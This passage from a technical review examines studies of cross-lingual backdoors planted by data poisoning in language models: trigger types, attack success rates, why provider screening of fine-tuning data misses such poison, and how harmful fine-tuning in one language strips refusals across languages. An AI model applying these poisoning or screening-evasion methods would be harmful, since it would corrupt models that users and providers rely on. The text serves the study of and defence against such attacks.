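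The Thai result on GPT-3.5-turbo is also evidence against a general habit of refusing in that model. After training on 1,000 Thai refusals, only 3.7% of its answers to triggered prompts in other languages were refusals, and there is no reason to expect a higher rate without the trigger. So fine-tuning on refusals in one language does not automatically make a model refuse in all of them. This result does not rule out a general habit in GPT-4o, where the rate was 95.0%.

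The brand name is better evidence that a specific behavior had spread, because a clean model would hardly ever mention a defunct airline in an answer about healthy living. But the model might have mentioned the airline in every Thai answer, with or without the trigger. The tests with paraphrased triggers have the same weakness, because a model that always refused would also pass them.

A transferred backdoor is the more likely explanation for at least part of the effect, but the size of its contribution in each language is unknown. The missing test would have taken little extra work, since the team only needed to rerun its 300 test instructions per language without the added sentence.

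### Fine-tuning services in 2026

Both models are now old, and OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning platform that He and colleagues used, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

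Existing fine-tuned models, including any poisoned ones, will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. The company will retire GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, eight days after it stops accepting new training jobs.

OpenAI and Microsoft have both screened the data that customers upload and then tested the finished model. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud service, as of March 2025, describes an automatic check of training data for harmful content such as hate, self-harm and violence. The training job fails if the check finds such content above a set level of severity. After training, Azure tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

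Some of the evidence on OpenAI's screening comes from customers' complaints. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a message rejecting a training file because it contained too many examples that broke the company's usage policies, or because it tried to make the model produce such output. The user says that the file was harmless and that OpenAI accepted it for GPT-3.5 but not for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model failed OpenAI's safety tests even though it was tuned on a data set that had previously passed them. These unverified accounts suggest that the checks vary between models and over time, so a data set that passed in 2024 might not pass now.

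Checks of this kind are poorly suited to the attacks in this section, because a polite refusal to discuss chemistry or the name of an airline contains no hate or violence. The experiments went ahead, so the poisoned data evidently passed whatever checks OpenAI applied at the time. Testing the finished model for harmful answers would not obviously help either, because such tests don't count needless refusals as harmful. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that even a model trained to behave more dangerously can look harmless in an evaluation, because it may misbehave only when a trigger known to the attacker is present.

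Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on a newer commercial model. Limited access may be one reason. A user in the May 2026 forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* notes that ordinary fine-tuning on examples was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, not for any of OpenAI's more recent models. Li and colleagues tested cross-lingual backdoors again in 2026, but on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, where the transfer failed completely.

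## What carries over: the trigger and the response

For a backdoor to work in an unpoisoned language, the model must react to the trigger in that language and then produce the planted response. Either step can fail on its own. In the invented cooking assistant example, one model might ignore marmalade in a Korean prompt, while another might react to it but mention penguins in Finnish. A test that looks for Korean remarks about penguins would score both models zero.

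If the model never shows the planted behaviour for any other reason, the attack success rate in language ℓ is the product of two probabilities:

$$\text{ASR}_\ell = P(\text{reacts to the trigger} \mid \ell) \times P(\text{gives the planted response} \mid \text{reacts}, \ell)$$

He et al. did not measure the two factors directly, but in some experiments they changed only the trigger or only the response, which helps show which step failed.

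### The same English sentence in every language

In one test on BLOOM, He and colleagues kept the trigger sentence in English for every language instead of translating it. The average attack success rate over the twelve languages was above 95% for the hateful sentence, the refusal in English and the brand name. They put the advantage over translated triggers at 35%. Compared with the averages for translated triggers, the gain is between 33 and 42 percentage points for the hateful sentence and the brand name, but at most about 25 points for refusals in English, because translated triggers already averaged 74.7% there.

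If twelve languages average more than 95%, each must be above 40%, even if the other eleven are all at 100%. So with the English trigger, BLOOM must have produced the hateful sentence in over 40% of its German answers and the brand name in over 40% of its Thai ones. With translated triggers, both rates were zero. Since BLOOM could give the planted response in German and Thai despite the 5,000 clean examples in each language, the translated triggers failed because it did not react to them.

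A fixed string carries over easily between languages because the model only has to recognise a sequence of characters it saw in training. The backdoor in the translation system poisoned through Tamil worked this way, and the cross-lingual attack X-BAT also uses a fixed string, in its case a rare token. A translated trigger often shares few words with the poisoned examples, so the model has to recognise its meaning.

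The two tests also involve different dangers. Few people writing in Thai would add an English sentence to their question, so a fixed English trigger is mostly useful to an attacker who can insert it into the input. But a Thai user could set off a translated trigger by accident.

### A topic or a person as the trigger

A text's topic can also serve as the trigger, with no added sentence. He et al. took 1,100 sports stories from a collection of English news and had GPT-3.5-turbo write an instruction for each. They kept 100 for testing and machine-translated the material. They again used Spanish and Indonesian as the poisoned languages on BLOOM. The table compares the sports topic with the translated trigger sentence in the unpoisoned languages.

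| Test language | Hateful sentence, trigger sentence | Hateful sentence, sports topic | Refusal in the instruction's language, trigger sentence | Refusal in the instruction's language, sports topic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 95.0% | 91.0% | 88.8% | 87.0% |
| French | 98.7% | 100.0% | 65.5% | 60.0% |
| Portuguese | 96.3% | 100.0% | 86.7% | 78.0% |
| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.0% | 88.7% | 56.5% |
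| Chinese | 92.3% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 77.0% |
| German | 0.0% | 78.0% | 21.5% | 46.0% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 57.0% | 32.0% | 6.0% |
| Korean | 2.0% | 45.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 37.5% | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | unclear | 2.5% | 2.5% |

For the hateful sentence, the paper reports 98.5% for Japanese but only 9.0% for Indonesian. Indonesian was a poisoned language, so the two figures were most likely swapped, which leaves the Japanese result unclear.

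The hateful sentence spread much further with the sports topic than with the trigger sentence, above all in German. This is another reason to doubt that missing pre-training data alone explains the failures in German, Korean and Thai. Refusals in the language of the instruction did not spread further with the topic. They averaged 41.9% over the ten languages, compared with 49.0% with the trigger sentence. In Korean, the topic produced the hateful sentence 45.0% of the time but a Korean refusal only 1.5% of the time. The model could evidently react to sports stories in Korean, so the problem was probably in producing the response. This comparison is indirect because each behaviour had its own poisoned model.

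A topic may transfer well as a trigger because signs of it appear throughout a text. Some of these signs, such as scores and the names of players and clubs, don't depend on meaning and often stay the same in translation. However, the model may simply have reacted to news in general, since the poisoned examples were all news stories and the clean ones were ordinary instructions. The same collection contains stories on other subjects, but He and colleagues report no test with them.

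The team also planted refusals in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, triggered by either the sports topic or the name of a former US president. They poisoned the French data in one set of tests and the Chinese data in another, and report near-perfect success rates in all the languages tested. For the name trigger, they chose languages with different scripts, so the model often had to recognise the name in a spelling absent from the poisoned data. Recognising a name this way is harder than matching a string. It is easier than understanding a translated sentence, because names usually sound similar across languages and a model will have seen famous ones in many scripts during pre-training.

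These triggers would affect far more people than a fixed sentence, and users would notice them more easily, because anyone who asked about sport would set off the backdoor. As with the trigger sentence, the results on the GPT models lack a comparison with refusals on inputs without the trigger.

### What the paraphrase test leaves open

Paraphrases provide the main evidence that GPT-4o reacted to the meaning of the trigger sentence. He et al. wrote four other sentences that expressed interest in the topic, translated them into the test languages and added them to the instructions. The average attack success rate stayed above 95%. They conclude that the attack affects how the model represents meaning and does not merely exploit wording.

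The result does rule out a backdoor that responds only to the exact sentence. But all four paraphrases were also short personal remarks added to the end of a request, and the task did not need them. The model may have learned to react to any remark of that kind, whatever it meant. GPT-4o may also have had a general habit of refusing, which its other results do not fully rule out. The three explanations make different predictions only for inputs that the team did not report testing:

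| Added to an ordinary instruction | If the model reacts to the remark's meaning | If it reacts to any added remark | If it refuses almost everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase of the trigger | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| A remark about the weather | Normal answer | Refusal | Refusal |
| Nothing | Normal answer | Normal answer | Refusal |

Testing a remark about the weather, with the same position and length, would therefore distinguish between the first two explanations. Testing a remark that the topic is boring would be more precise, because it would show whether the model distinguishes interest in the topic from any other comment on it.

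Other research shows that backdoored models can react to triggers their attackers did not choose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different trigger words also set off backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that controls a robot. The trigger included a code word in brackets, which worked 67% of the time. Paraphrases in ordinary language never worked, but two unrelated words in the same kind of brackets worked 48% and 32% of the time. That model had learned the trigger's form, not its meaning. GPT-4o may have learned something quite different, because a bracketed code word stands out far more than a friendly sentence, but the paraphrases alone cannot show that it did.

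A better test could be modeled on research into image generators. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the trigger is a short scene described in words. The researchers tested prompts that omitted or changed the subject, action, object or setting, as well as prompts with a similar or unrelated meaning. For a cross-lingual backdoor, a tester would translate the prompts that nearly match the trigger into every language, because a model might distinguish them from the trigger in French but not in Thai.

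The training data also affect how precisely a model learns its trigger. The training sets for the conditional backdoors in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) contained about as many near misses (inputs similar to the trigger, paired with normal answers) as examples of the real trigger. He and colleagues describe no near misses in their data, and their clean examples did not train the model to distinguish the friendly sentence from other remarks.

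### The language of the answer

On BLOOM, English refusals spread further than refusals in the language of the instruction. Both versions of the attack used the same poisoned languages and translated trigger, so the difference must come from the response.

Both versions of the attack require an English refusal when the instruction is in English, but their success rates differed. The rate was 99.8% when the poisoned Spanish and Indonesian examples contained English refusals, and 88.8% when they contained Spanish and Indonesian ones. BLOOM's developers had deliberately included English in its pre-training, so poor English probably doesn't explain the gap. It was probably harder for the model to refuse in a language with no planted refusals in its training data.

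Some of the failures were refusals in the wrong language. In examples from He et al., poisoned BLOOM answered English, French and Chinese instructions with a refusal in Spanish. The trigger had worked, but the researchers counted these attacks as failures because the refusal was not in the user's language. They don't say how common this was, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two versions it explains.

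He and colleagues write that the fixed English trigger gave the intended result for only 10% of the test data, and that most answers were refusals in Spanish or Indonesian. They report that with translated triggers, over 90% of test inputs produced refusals in the input's own language. Both percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The average success rate for such refusals with translated triggers was only 57.4%, so the 90% may be a share of the refusals and not of all answers. The 10% seems too low, because Spanish and Indonesian inputs alone make up a sixth of the test data, and a refusal in the input's own language is the intended result.

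If the general finding is right, the poisoned data may explain it. With translated triggers, a Spanish trigger sentence always came before a Spanish refusal and an Indonesian one before an Indonesian refusal, so the model could learn to refuse in the trigger's language. The fixed English trigger came only before refusals in Spanish and Indonesian, so the model may have linked it directly to those two languages. An attacker who used the fixed trigger would reach more languages, but a Korean user who received a refusal in Spanish would quickly suspect a fault.

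A fixed English response does not always spread more easily than one in the user's language. With translated triggers, BLOOM never produced the hateful sentence in German but refused in German 21.5% of the time. GPT-4o usually gave the planted refusal in each of the 26 languages the researchers requested.

A test that counts only English responses can miss a backdoor. He et al. poisoned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the hateful sentence or the refusal in English. By that measure, the average success rate was below 12% for both attacks, and the rates were low even in the poisoned languages. But when they read the answers, they found that the model often expressed hatred or refused in the language of the instruction.

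Counting both kinds raised Llama 3's success rates considerably, but they remained below those of BLOOM, Llama 2 and Gemma, which mostly gave the planted response in English. Llama 3's behaviour is surprising because the poisoned examples for these two attacks contained only English responses. The model had apparently learned the meaning of the planted response rather than its exact wording. A tester who searched its answers for the English sentence would have missed most of the successful attacks.

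### When the language itself is the trigger

In some attacks, the trigger is the language of the input rather than its content. In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a trigger from mixed languages by dividing a text into two or three segments and translating each into a chosen language, with the languages always in the same order. They poisoned 5% of the training examples for three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, predicting the ratings of product reviews, and answering questions. The attack succeeded 91% to 100% of the time on Llama 3 and two Qwen2 models.

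Zheng and colleagues also ran a control that the paraphrase test lacked. When they used a different translation system on Llama 3, which changed the wording but kept the pattern, the backdoor still worked every time. It never worked when they replaced one of the languages, removed one, or swapped two of them.

Each clean training example was in a single language, so Llama 3 could have fitted the data equally well by reacting to every mixture of languages, but it learned a narrower rule. This is some evidence against the idea that GPT-4o reacted to any added remark, because it shows that a model does not necessarily react to everything its training data don't rule out.

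*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a single language as the trigger. The aim is to give German speakers, for example, insulting or wrong answers while everyone else gets normal ones. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests on the task used in training. The backdoor almost never activated on English inputs, except in one setting where it activated 40.5% of the time in one model.

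The trigger also depended on the task. A Llama 3.1 model poisoned with German questions from one commonsense quiz showed the planted behaviour on 97.8% of that quiz's German questions, but on only 4.6% of German questions from a quiz about everyday physics. Wang and colleagues then tried a training method meant to make the backdoor work on any task. On the same model, the method raised the backdoor's average success rate over six tasks from 40.5% to 77.9% for French but lowered it from 29.1% to 23.0% for Italian.

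Li and colleagues discuss these attacks and *TUBA* as three related directions of research. But *TUBA* measures whether behaviour learned in one language appears in others, whereas the *BadLingual* attack is meant to affect only one. If a German backdoor also affected French speakers, the attack would have partly failed. A high success rate in German is therefore not evidence of cross-lingual transfer. Zheng and colleagues likewise say their work is not about cross-lingual transfer. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a fixed trigger planted during pre-training makes the model change language, so the language is part of the response.

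Work on how models learn facts suggests why a behaviour might stay in one language. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial multilingual data. They varied how closely each fact was tied to the language it appeared in, and how easily the model could identify that language. Depending on these factors, the models developed either shared or separate internal representations of the languages. Facts transferred between languages only when the representations were shared.

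In a backdoor triggered by German, the language is easy to identify and reliably predicts the planted answer. In the main experiments of He and colleagues, only a fifth of the examples in a poisoned language were bad, so the trigger sentence predicted the planted answer much better than the language did. The comparison with Blum and colleagues is loose, since they studied facts in very small models, not backdoors in large ones.

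It is also uncertain how well a language-triggered backdoor stays within its language. The main tests of normal behaviour in *BadLingual* used English inputs, which are easy to distinguish from German, French or Italian. A language more similar to the trigger language would be a harder test. If a model poisoned to insult German speakers also insulted Dutch speakers, that would be cross-lingual transfer the attacker did not want.

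## Why some models transfer backdoors and others do not

He et al. conclude that the more powerful a model is, the more easily a backdoor spreads between its languages. Their results for BLOOM and the GPT models fit this, but those for Llama 3 do not. In 2025, another team planted the same backdoor in three models of similar size. It spread widely in one, a little in another, and hardly at all in the one built to be multilingual. A 2026 test found no spread in any of three small models, but its design means it may not have tested a backdoor at all.

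### Larger models in one family

To study the effect of size, He and colleagues attacked four versions of BLOOM, with 560 million, 1.7 billion, 3 billion and 7.1 billion parameters. For each model, they poisoned 20% of the Spanish data and 20% of the Indonesian data. The average attack success rate rose with size. For refusals in the language of the instruction, the largest model averaged 57.4%, almost twice the smallest model's average.

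These averages include the two poisoned languages, Spanish and Indonesian, which hides part of the growth in transfer. Even if the smallest model refused every triggered request in those two, it must have averaged at least 14% in the ten unpoisoned languages. The largest model averaged 49.0% in those ten, so transfer may have more than tripled. The increase was smaller if the smallest model had learned the backdoor less well in Spanish and Indonesian, because part of the improvement would then have come from planting the backdoor more successfully in those two languages.

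This is the best evidence for the claim because the four models belong to one family and differ mainly in size. The comparison between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o also supports it, although OpenAI has not disclosed how the two differ.

Tests in a single language show no such steady effect of model size. Li and colleagues planted several backdoors in Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. One backdoor made the model insert a line of code whenever a certain topic came up. It worked 69.0% of the time on the smallest model, 71.5% on the middle one and 64.5% on the largest. Another, planted in models set up to carry out computer tasks, made them run a malicious command. When 31 of the 187 training examples were poisoned, it worked 90% of the time on the smallest model, 20% on the middle one and never on the largest. These tests measured only how easily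 a backdoor takes hold in one language, which it must do before it can spread to others.

### Gemma and Llama 3

He and colleagues also attacked Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Google's Gemma (7 billion), which were all pre-trained mostly on English data. Gemma was more vulnerable than BLOOM to every attack they tried. Three of the attacks had an average success rate of about 95% on Gemma across the twelve languages. Even if the rate was 100% in both poisoned languages, the other ten must have averaged about 94%. A backdoor therefore spread further in a mostly English model than in BLOOM, which its developers had designed for 46 languages.

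The team attributes the attacks' success on Gemma to its strong general performance, but their own results for Llama 3 contradict that explanation. Llama 3 outperforms Gemma on several public benchmarks, yet the attacks worked much less well on it, except for refusals in the language of the instruction. Llama 3 often gave the planted response in the user's language instead of English, but that explains only part of the gap.

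Llama 3's low averages for the hateful sentence and the English refusal are also poor evidence about transfer, because the rates were low even in the poisoned languages. A low average over all twelve languages can mean that the backdoor did not spread or that the model never learned it.

In the published version of the paper, He and colleagues add Qwen2.5, which was pre-trained mostly on English and Chinese, to the list of susceptible models. A backdoor can evidently spread between languages without broad multilingual pre-training.

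### One rare token in three models

In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) tested whether a backdoor planted in a toxicity classifier in one language also works in its other languages, an attack they call X-BAT. They used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model Cohere built to be multilingual.

The models labeled each sentence on a four-level scale from not toxic to highly toxic. The data covered English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Hindi. In the main experiment, the researchers poisoned 800 examples in one language by adding a rare, almost meaningless token to neutral sentences and changing their labels to toxic. They report that this poisoned 3.3% of all the data, which implies a total of about 24,000 examples. If the languages had equal shares, each had about 4,000 examples, so about 20% of the poisoned language's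 data was poisoned. The rate was the same for BLOOM's poisoned languages.

X-BAT used the same trigger token in every language, and its planted response was one of the labels in the prompt. Its backdoor should therefore transfer more easily than one in which a translated sentence triggers a refusal in the user's language.

Beniwal and colleagues poisoned each of the six languages in turn and tested all six each time, which gave 36 results per model. They describe the average of these 36 results as cross-lingual transfer, and report 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama 3.1 and 13.5% for Aya. But in six of the 36 results, the test language is the poisoned one. The published average is therefore

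$$\text{published average} = \frac{6 \times \text{same-language average} + 30 \times \text{cross-language average}}{36}$$

The paper includes all 36 results for each model, so the two parts can be separated:

| Model | Published average | Same language | Other languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B | 71.6% | 97.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 13.5% | 74.8% | 1.2% |

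The correction changes Gemma's figure little, but Aya's published figure is eleven times its real transfer rate of 1.2%. That rate is close to no transfer, because the trigger produced the toxic label less than 1% of the time even in the clean versions of the three models.

Aya's result is also a real failure of transfer, unlike some of the results for Llama 3. The backdoor worked on 94.2% of German sentences when German was poisoned and on 94.4% of Portuguese sentences when Portuguese was poisoned, so Aya had clearly learned to react to the token. But the same token usually had no effect in other languages, and only one of the 30 cross-language results was above 2% (German to Portuguese, at 12.4%). Aya had apparently learned to react to the combination of the token and the language. This narrower rule fit the training data because the token never appeared in the other five languages.

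Gemma mostly learned the broader rule, except when it was poisoned in Hindi. Poisoning in Hindi gave a success rate of 86.6% in Hindi but only 0.4% in English and no more than 1.8% in any other language. Backdoors planted in the other five languages spread easily to Hindi, with an average success rate of 78.5%. Without the models poisoned in Hindi, Gemma's cross-language average would be 79.5%.

On Llama 3.1, however, a backdoor planted in Hindi did spread, working on 36.4% of German sentences and 25.0% of Portuguese ones. One planted in Portuguese worked on at most 3.0% of sentences in any other language. As with BLOOM, a language that spreads a backdoor in one model may not do so in another.

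### Did the trigger cause the errors?

Beniwal and colleagues do not report how often the poisoned models labelled neutral sentences toxic when the trigger was absent, but their accuracy figures give a partial answer. Half of the test sentences were toxic and half were neutral, so a model that labelled almost every neutral sentence toxic could get only about 50% right. Gemma poisoned in English scored 67.3% on ordinary German sentences but mislabelled 99.6% of the German sentences that contained the trigger, so the trigger must have affected its labels.

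The evidence for transfer is less clear for Llama 3.1. Its average accuracy across the six languages was 77.6% after clean tuning, but 64.8% in the versions poisoned at the 3.3% rate. If some of the extra errors were neutral sentences labelled toxic, part of the apparent transfer came from a general loss of accuracy.

### More poison, less transfer

The researchers repeated the experiment with 600 and 1,000 poisoned examples, or 2.5% and 4.2% of the data. The difference between the models looks much less stable in these results. Each cell in the table shows the average in the poisoned language, followed by the average in the other five.

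| Model | 2.5% of all data | 3.3% of all data | 4.2% of all data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B | 96.0% / 57.8% | 97.5% / 66.4% | 89.2% / 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.8% / 4.0% | 55.6% / 10.9% | 88.0% / 8.6% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73.4% / 2.3% | 74.8% / 1.2% | 74.6% / 0.9% |

At the highest poisoning rate, Gemma's transfer fell sharply, and most of the remaining transfer came from the model poisoned in Portuguese. When the researchers poisoned English, the backdoor's average success rate in the other five languages was 98.2% with 600 poisoned examples, 94.4% with 800 and 1.5% with 1,000. With 1,000 examples, the backdoor still worked on 71.8% of English sentences. Gemma and Llama 3.1 had learned the backdoor about equally well by then, and their transfer rates were only about five points apart.

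There is no obvious reason why 200 more poisoned examples should stop a backdoor from spreading. On BLOOM, more poison increased the average success rate or left it about the same. A difference in training is a more likely cause. Beniwal and colleagues trained small adapters instead of changing all the weights. They list their settings only as ranges, such as three to five passes over the data and two learning rates, one ten times the other, and do not say which settings produced which result. The learning rate alone can make a large difference, as it did when Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch languages.

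Gemma's accuracy also suggests that the runs differed in more than the poison. The version tuned on clean data averaged 59.4% on ordinary sentences, compared with 75.7% for the versions poisoned at the 3.3% rate. Poisoned labels should not make a classifier 16 points more accurate. At that rate, the versions poisoned in Italian and in Portuguese have the same accuracy figures in five of the six languages, which may be a copying mistake.

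A second set of results adds little independent support. The team repeated the experiment with the same token written in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and reports that success rates changed by less than 1%. Outside the Hindi test results, the figures for the two triggers match almost perfectly to the decimal place, which separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce. But some of Gemma's Hindi results differ widely between the two triggers. With English poisoned at the 3.3% rate, the backdoor worked on 92.6% of Hindi sentences with the first trigger and 0.4% with the second.

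Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on the model's architecture and the mix of languages in its pre-training data. However, the three models differ in both, and in their earlier tuning, so it is impossible to tell from their results which of these matters. Aya's result is the most reliable because it stayed nearly the same at all three poisoning rates. Gemma's results show that a backdoor can spread to nearly every test sentence in another language, but not that it usually will.

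### The failed replication of 2026

In their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested a simplified version of the attack by He and colleagues. They used the three small models from their other tests, none of which had been instruction-tuned before. The training data consisted of 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French. They replaced 200 answers in either English or Chinese with ones that mentioned a fast-food chain, poisoning 10% of that language's data and 3.3% of the total.

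The team made one kind of bad answer by inserting the name at a random position and another by having GPT-5.1 rewrite the answer so that the name fitted naturally. They then tested each model on 300 instructions per language. All 24 cross-language results were 0%, covering three models, two poisoned languages, both kinds of bad answer and two unpoisoned test languages for each poisoned language.

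Li and colleagues suggest that small models may not represent different languages similarly enough for a backdoor to spread. They note that this would fit the BLOOM results, where transfer increased with size. But size alone can't explain the zero results. The smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, was smaller than any model they tested, yet it must have averaged at least 14% in the unpoisoned languages for one kind of refusal.

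A simpler explanation for some of the zeros is that the backdoor barely worked even in English. After English poisoning, the Llama model with 3 billion parameters mentioned the chain in two of 300 English answers (0.7%) with the inserted name and three of 300 (1.0%) with the rewritten answers. On BLOOM, the hateful sentence planted in one language appeared on average about 8% as often in the other languages as in the poisoned one. At the same rate of transfer, the Llama model would be expected to mention the chain less than once in all 1,200 Chinese and French answers, so zero was the most likely result.

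The 12 results from Chinese poisoning are more informative. Li and colleagues write that the attack worked far better in Chinese than in English when each was the poisoned language. If the success rate in Chinese was even 20%, we would expect more than 50 mentions of the chain across the English and French tests, based on the proportion from BLOOM, so finding none would be a real difference between the experiments.

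But it is unclear whether this tested a backdoor. The paper describes changes to the answers in the training data but does not describe a trigger in the instructions. Without a trigger, nothing in the instructions separates the 200 bad English examples from the 1,800 clean ones, so the model is unlikely to mention the chain in any particular answer. In another of the team's tests, which deliberately used no trigger, the same three models mentioned the chain in only 4.0% to 7.4% of their answers after 10% of the training data was poisoned.

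The lack of a trigger would also explain why the backdoor did not spread. In BLOOM's training data, the clean examples in other languages did not contain the trigger, so they did not contradict the backdoor. If the 2026 test had no trigger, the 4,000 clean examples in the other two languages trained the model not to mention the chain in those languages. The language of the instruction would then have been the only useful clue to when the name should appear, and a model that followed it would produce these zeros.

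The researchers may have used a trigger and left it out of the description. If so, the low English rates are surprising, because the same Llama model learned another backdoor well from far fewer examples. Twenty harmful examples with a long quotation as the trigger were enough to make it comply with 96% of harmful requests that included the quotation, compared with 10% of those that did not. Its 1% rate in English therefore points to a problem with this particular attack.

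The planted name may also have made transfer harder. He et al. used one brand name in every language, but Li et al. planted an English phrase in English answers and its Chinese equivalent in Chinese ones. They do not explain which spelling counted as a success in French. A model poisoned in Chinese might have had to translate the name as well, and BLOOM's results suggest that a response in the user's language is harder to transfer than a fixed English one.

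The test would have been hard even with a clearly described trigger, because it used a fifth as many poisoned examples as the one-language attacks on BLOOM and planted a brand name, which He and colleagues found difficult to spread from a single poisoned language. Most of the very high success rates on BLOOM came from poisoning two languages.

### What could explain the disagreement

The three sets of experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

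| | He and colleagues, BLOOM | Beniwal and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 560 million to 7.1 billion | 7 to 8 billion | 1 to 4 billion |
| Instruction tuning before the attack | No | Yes | No |
| Languages in the new training data | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Languages poisoned at once | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Poisoned examples per poisoned language | 1,000 in the main tests | 600 to 1,000 | 200 |
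| Trigger | Mostly a translated sentence | One fixed token | None described |
| Planted behaviour | Hateful sentence, refusal or brand name | Toxic label | Brand name |
| Weights trained | All | A small adapter | All |

Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Aya are similar in size and received the same trigger, task and kind of data, including clean data in the other languages. Their cross-language averages at the 3.3% rate still ranged from 1.2% to 66.4%, so these factors cannot fully explain the differences. The cause must lie in the models, their earlier tuning or the training settings.

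The training method probably affects whether a backdoor takes hold at all. Li and colleagues attacked models that carry out computer tasks. They first tried adapters, but these did not plant the backdoor effectively in their small models, so they trained all the weights instead. With that change, and with half of the training examples poisoned, the backdoor worked every time, but the larger models also often ran the malicious command without the trigger. Changing the method to raise the success rate may therefore make the backdoor less specific, which would make apparent transfer harder to interpret.

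The type of trigger may determine how much a model's ability affects transfer. A model with strong multilingual ability can recognise a trigger sentence in translation, which may explain why the larger BLOOM models transfer more. Recognising a fixed token doesn't require this ability, and a more capable model might even transfer less with one, because it can easily tell languages apart and learn to respond to the token in only one of them. Aya's results fit this idea, but no experiment has tested it.

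Two separate studies found that backdoors spread more between languages in Gemma than in Llama 3 family models. This held for translated sentences and a fixed token, and for free text and labels. But in both studies, the Llama model often learned the backdoor less well, and in the second, the difference in transfer nearly disappeared once both models had learned it about equally well.

The claim that more capable models are more vulnerable has reasonable support within the BLOOM family, for translated triggers and two poisoned languages. It does not predict which of two models from different families will be more vulnerable. The claim that more multilingual models are more vulnerable has weaker support, because backdoors transferred much more in Gemma than in Aya, which is more multilingual. This is consistent with the finding that BLOOM's backdoors spread mainly to languages in its planned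 pre-training data, since that finding is about differences between languages within one model.

A fairer comparison would plant the same backdoor in several models, train each until the backdoor worked equally well in the poisoned language, and then measure how well it worked in other languages. It would also repeat each training run several times with the same settings. For English-poisoned Gemma, the published cross-language averages range from 1.5% to 98.2%, so one run per model is not enough to rank models by how easily a backdoor spreads.

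## Losing safety training through fine-tuning in one language

Unlike a backdoor, a fine-tuning attack lets anyone get harmful answers without knowing a trigger. In the main multilingual experiment, fine-tuning on harmful examples in one language removed refusals in every language tested, far more consistently than backdoors spread in BLOOM or Llama 3. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, but the effect varies by model and language, and sometimes it strengthens refusals instead.

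### One hundred harmful examples

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a few training steps on a few harmful examples could undo the safety training of open and commercial models. The follow-up studies used English. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025, first posted in October 2024), Poppi, Yong and colleagues examined what happens in a model's other languages after such fine-tuning.

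The researchers attacked Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open models that normally refuse harmful requests. They randomly drew 100 pairs from BeaverTails, a public English collection of questions and answers, in which the user asks for something harmful and the answer provides it. They machine-translated these pairs into eight other languages and trained the models on one language at a time, for a single pass over the data. The training data contained no harmless examples in any language.

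The researchers then sent the models harmful requests in nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Russian and Tagalog. The requests came from two existing collections, one with 315 prompts and one with about 1,000. Two other models judged the answers. One was Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, and the other was the general-purpose Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. An answer counted as harmful only if both judges said so. If J₁ and J₂ are the two verdicts on answer y to request x, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, the violation rate over N requests is

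$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\{J_1(x_i,y_i),\;J_2(x_i,y_i)\}$$

This rule reduces false alarms, but it misses every harmful answer that even one judge fails to recognise. Poppi and colleagues say the judges may be more sensitive in some languages than others, which would distort comparisons between languages.

The table shows the violation rates before and after tuning on the 100 English examples.

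| Test language | Qwen-2, before | Qwen-2, after | Llama 3.1, before | Llama 3.1, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English (tuning language) | 0.0% | 50.8% | 1.3% | 60.0% |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 1.0% | 58.4% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 59.7% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 9.5% | 57.4% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 0.3% | 55.2% |

On Llama, the violation rate rose by an average of 55.0 percentage points in the four languages other than English, 94% of the rise in English. On Qwen-2, the average rise was 40.7 points, 80% of the rise in English. By comparison, a hateful sentence planted in one of BLOOM's languages appeared only about 8% as often in the others.

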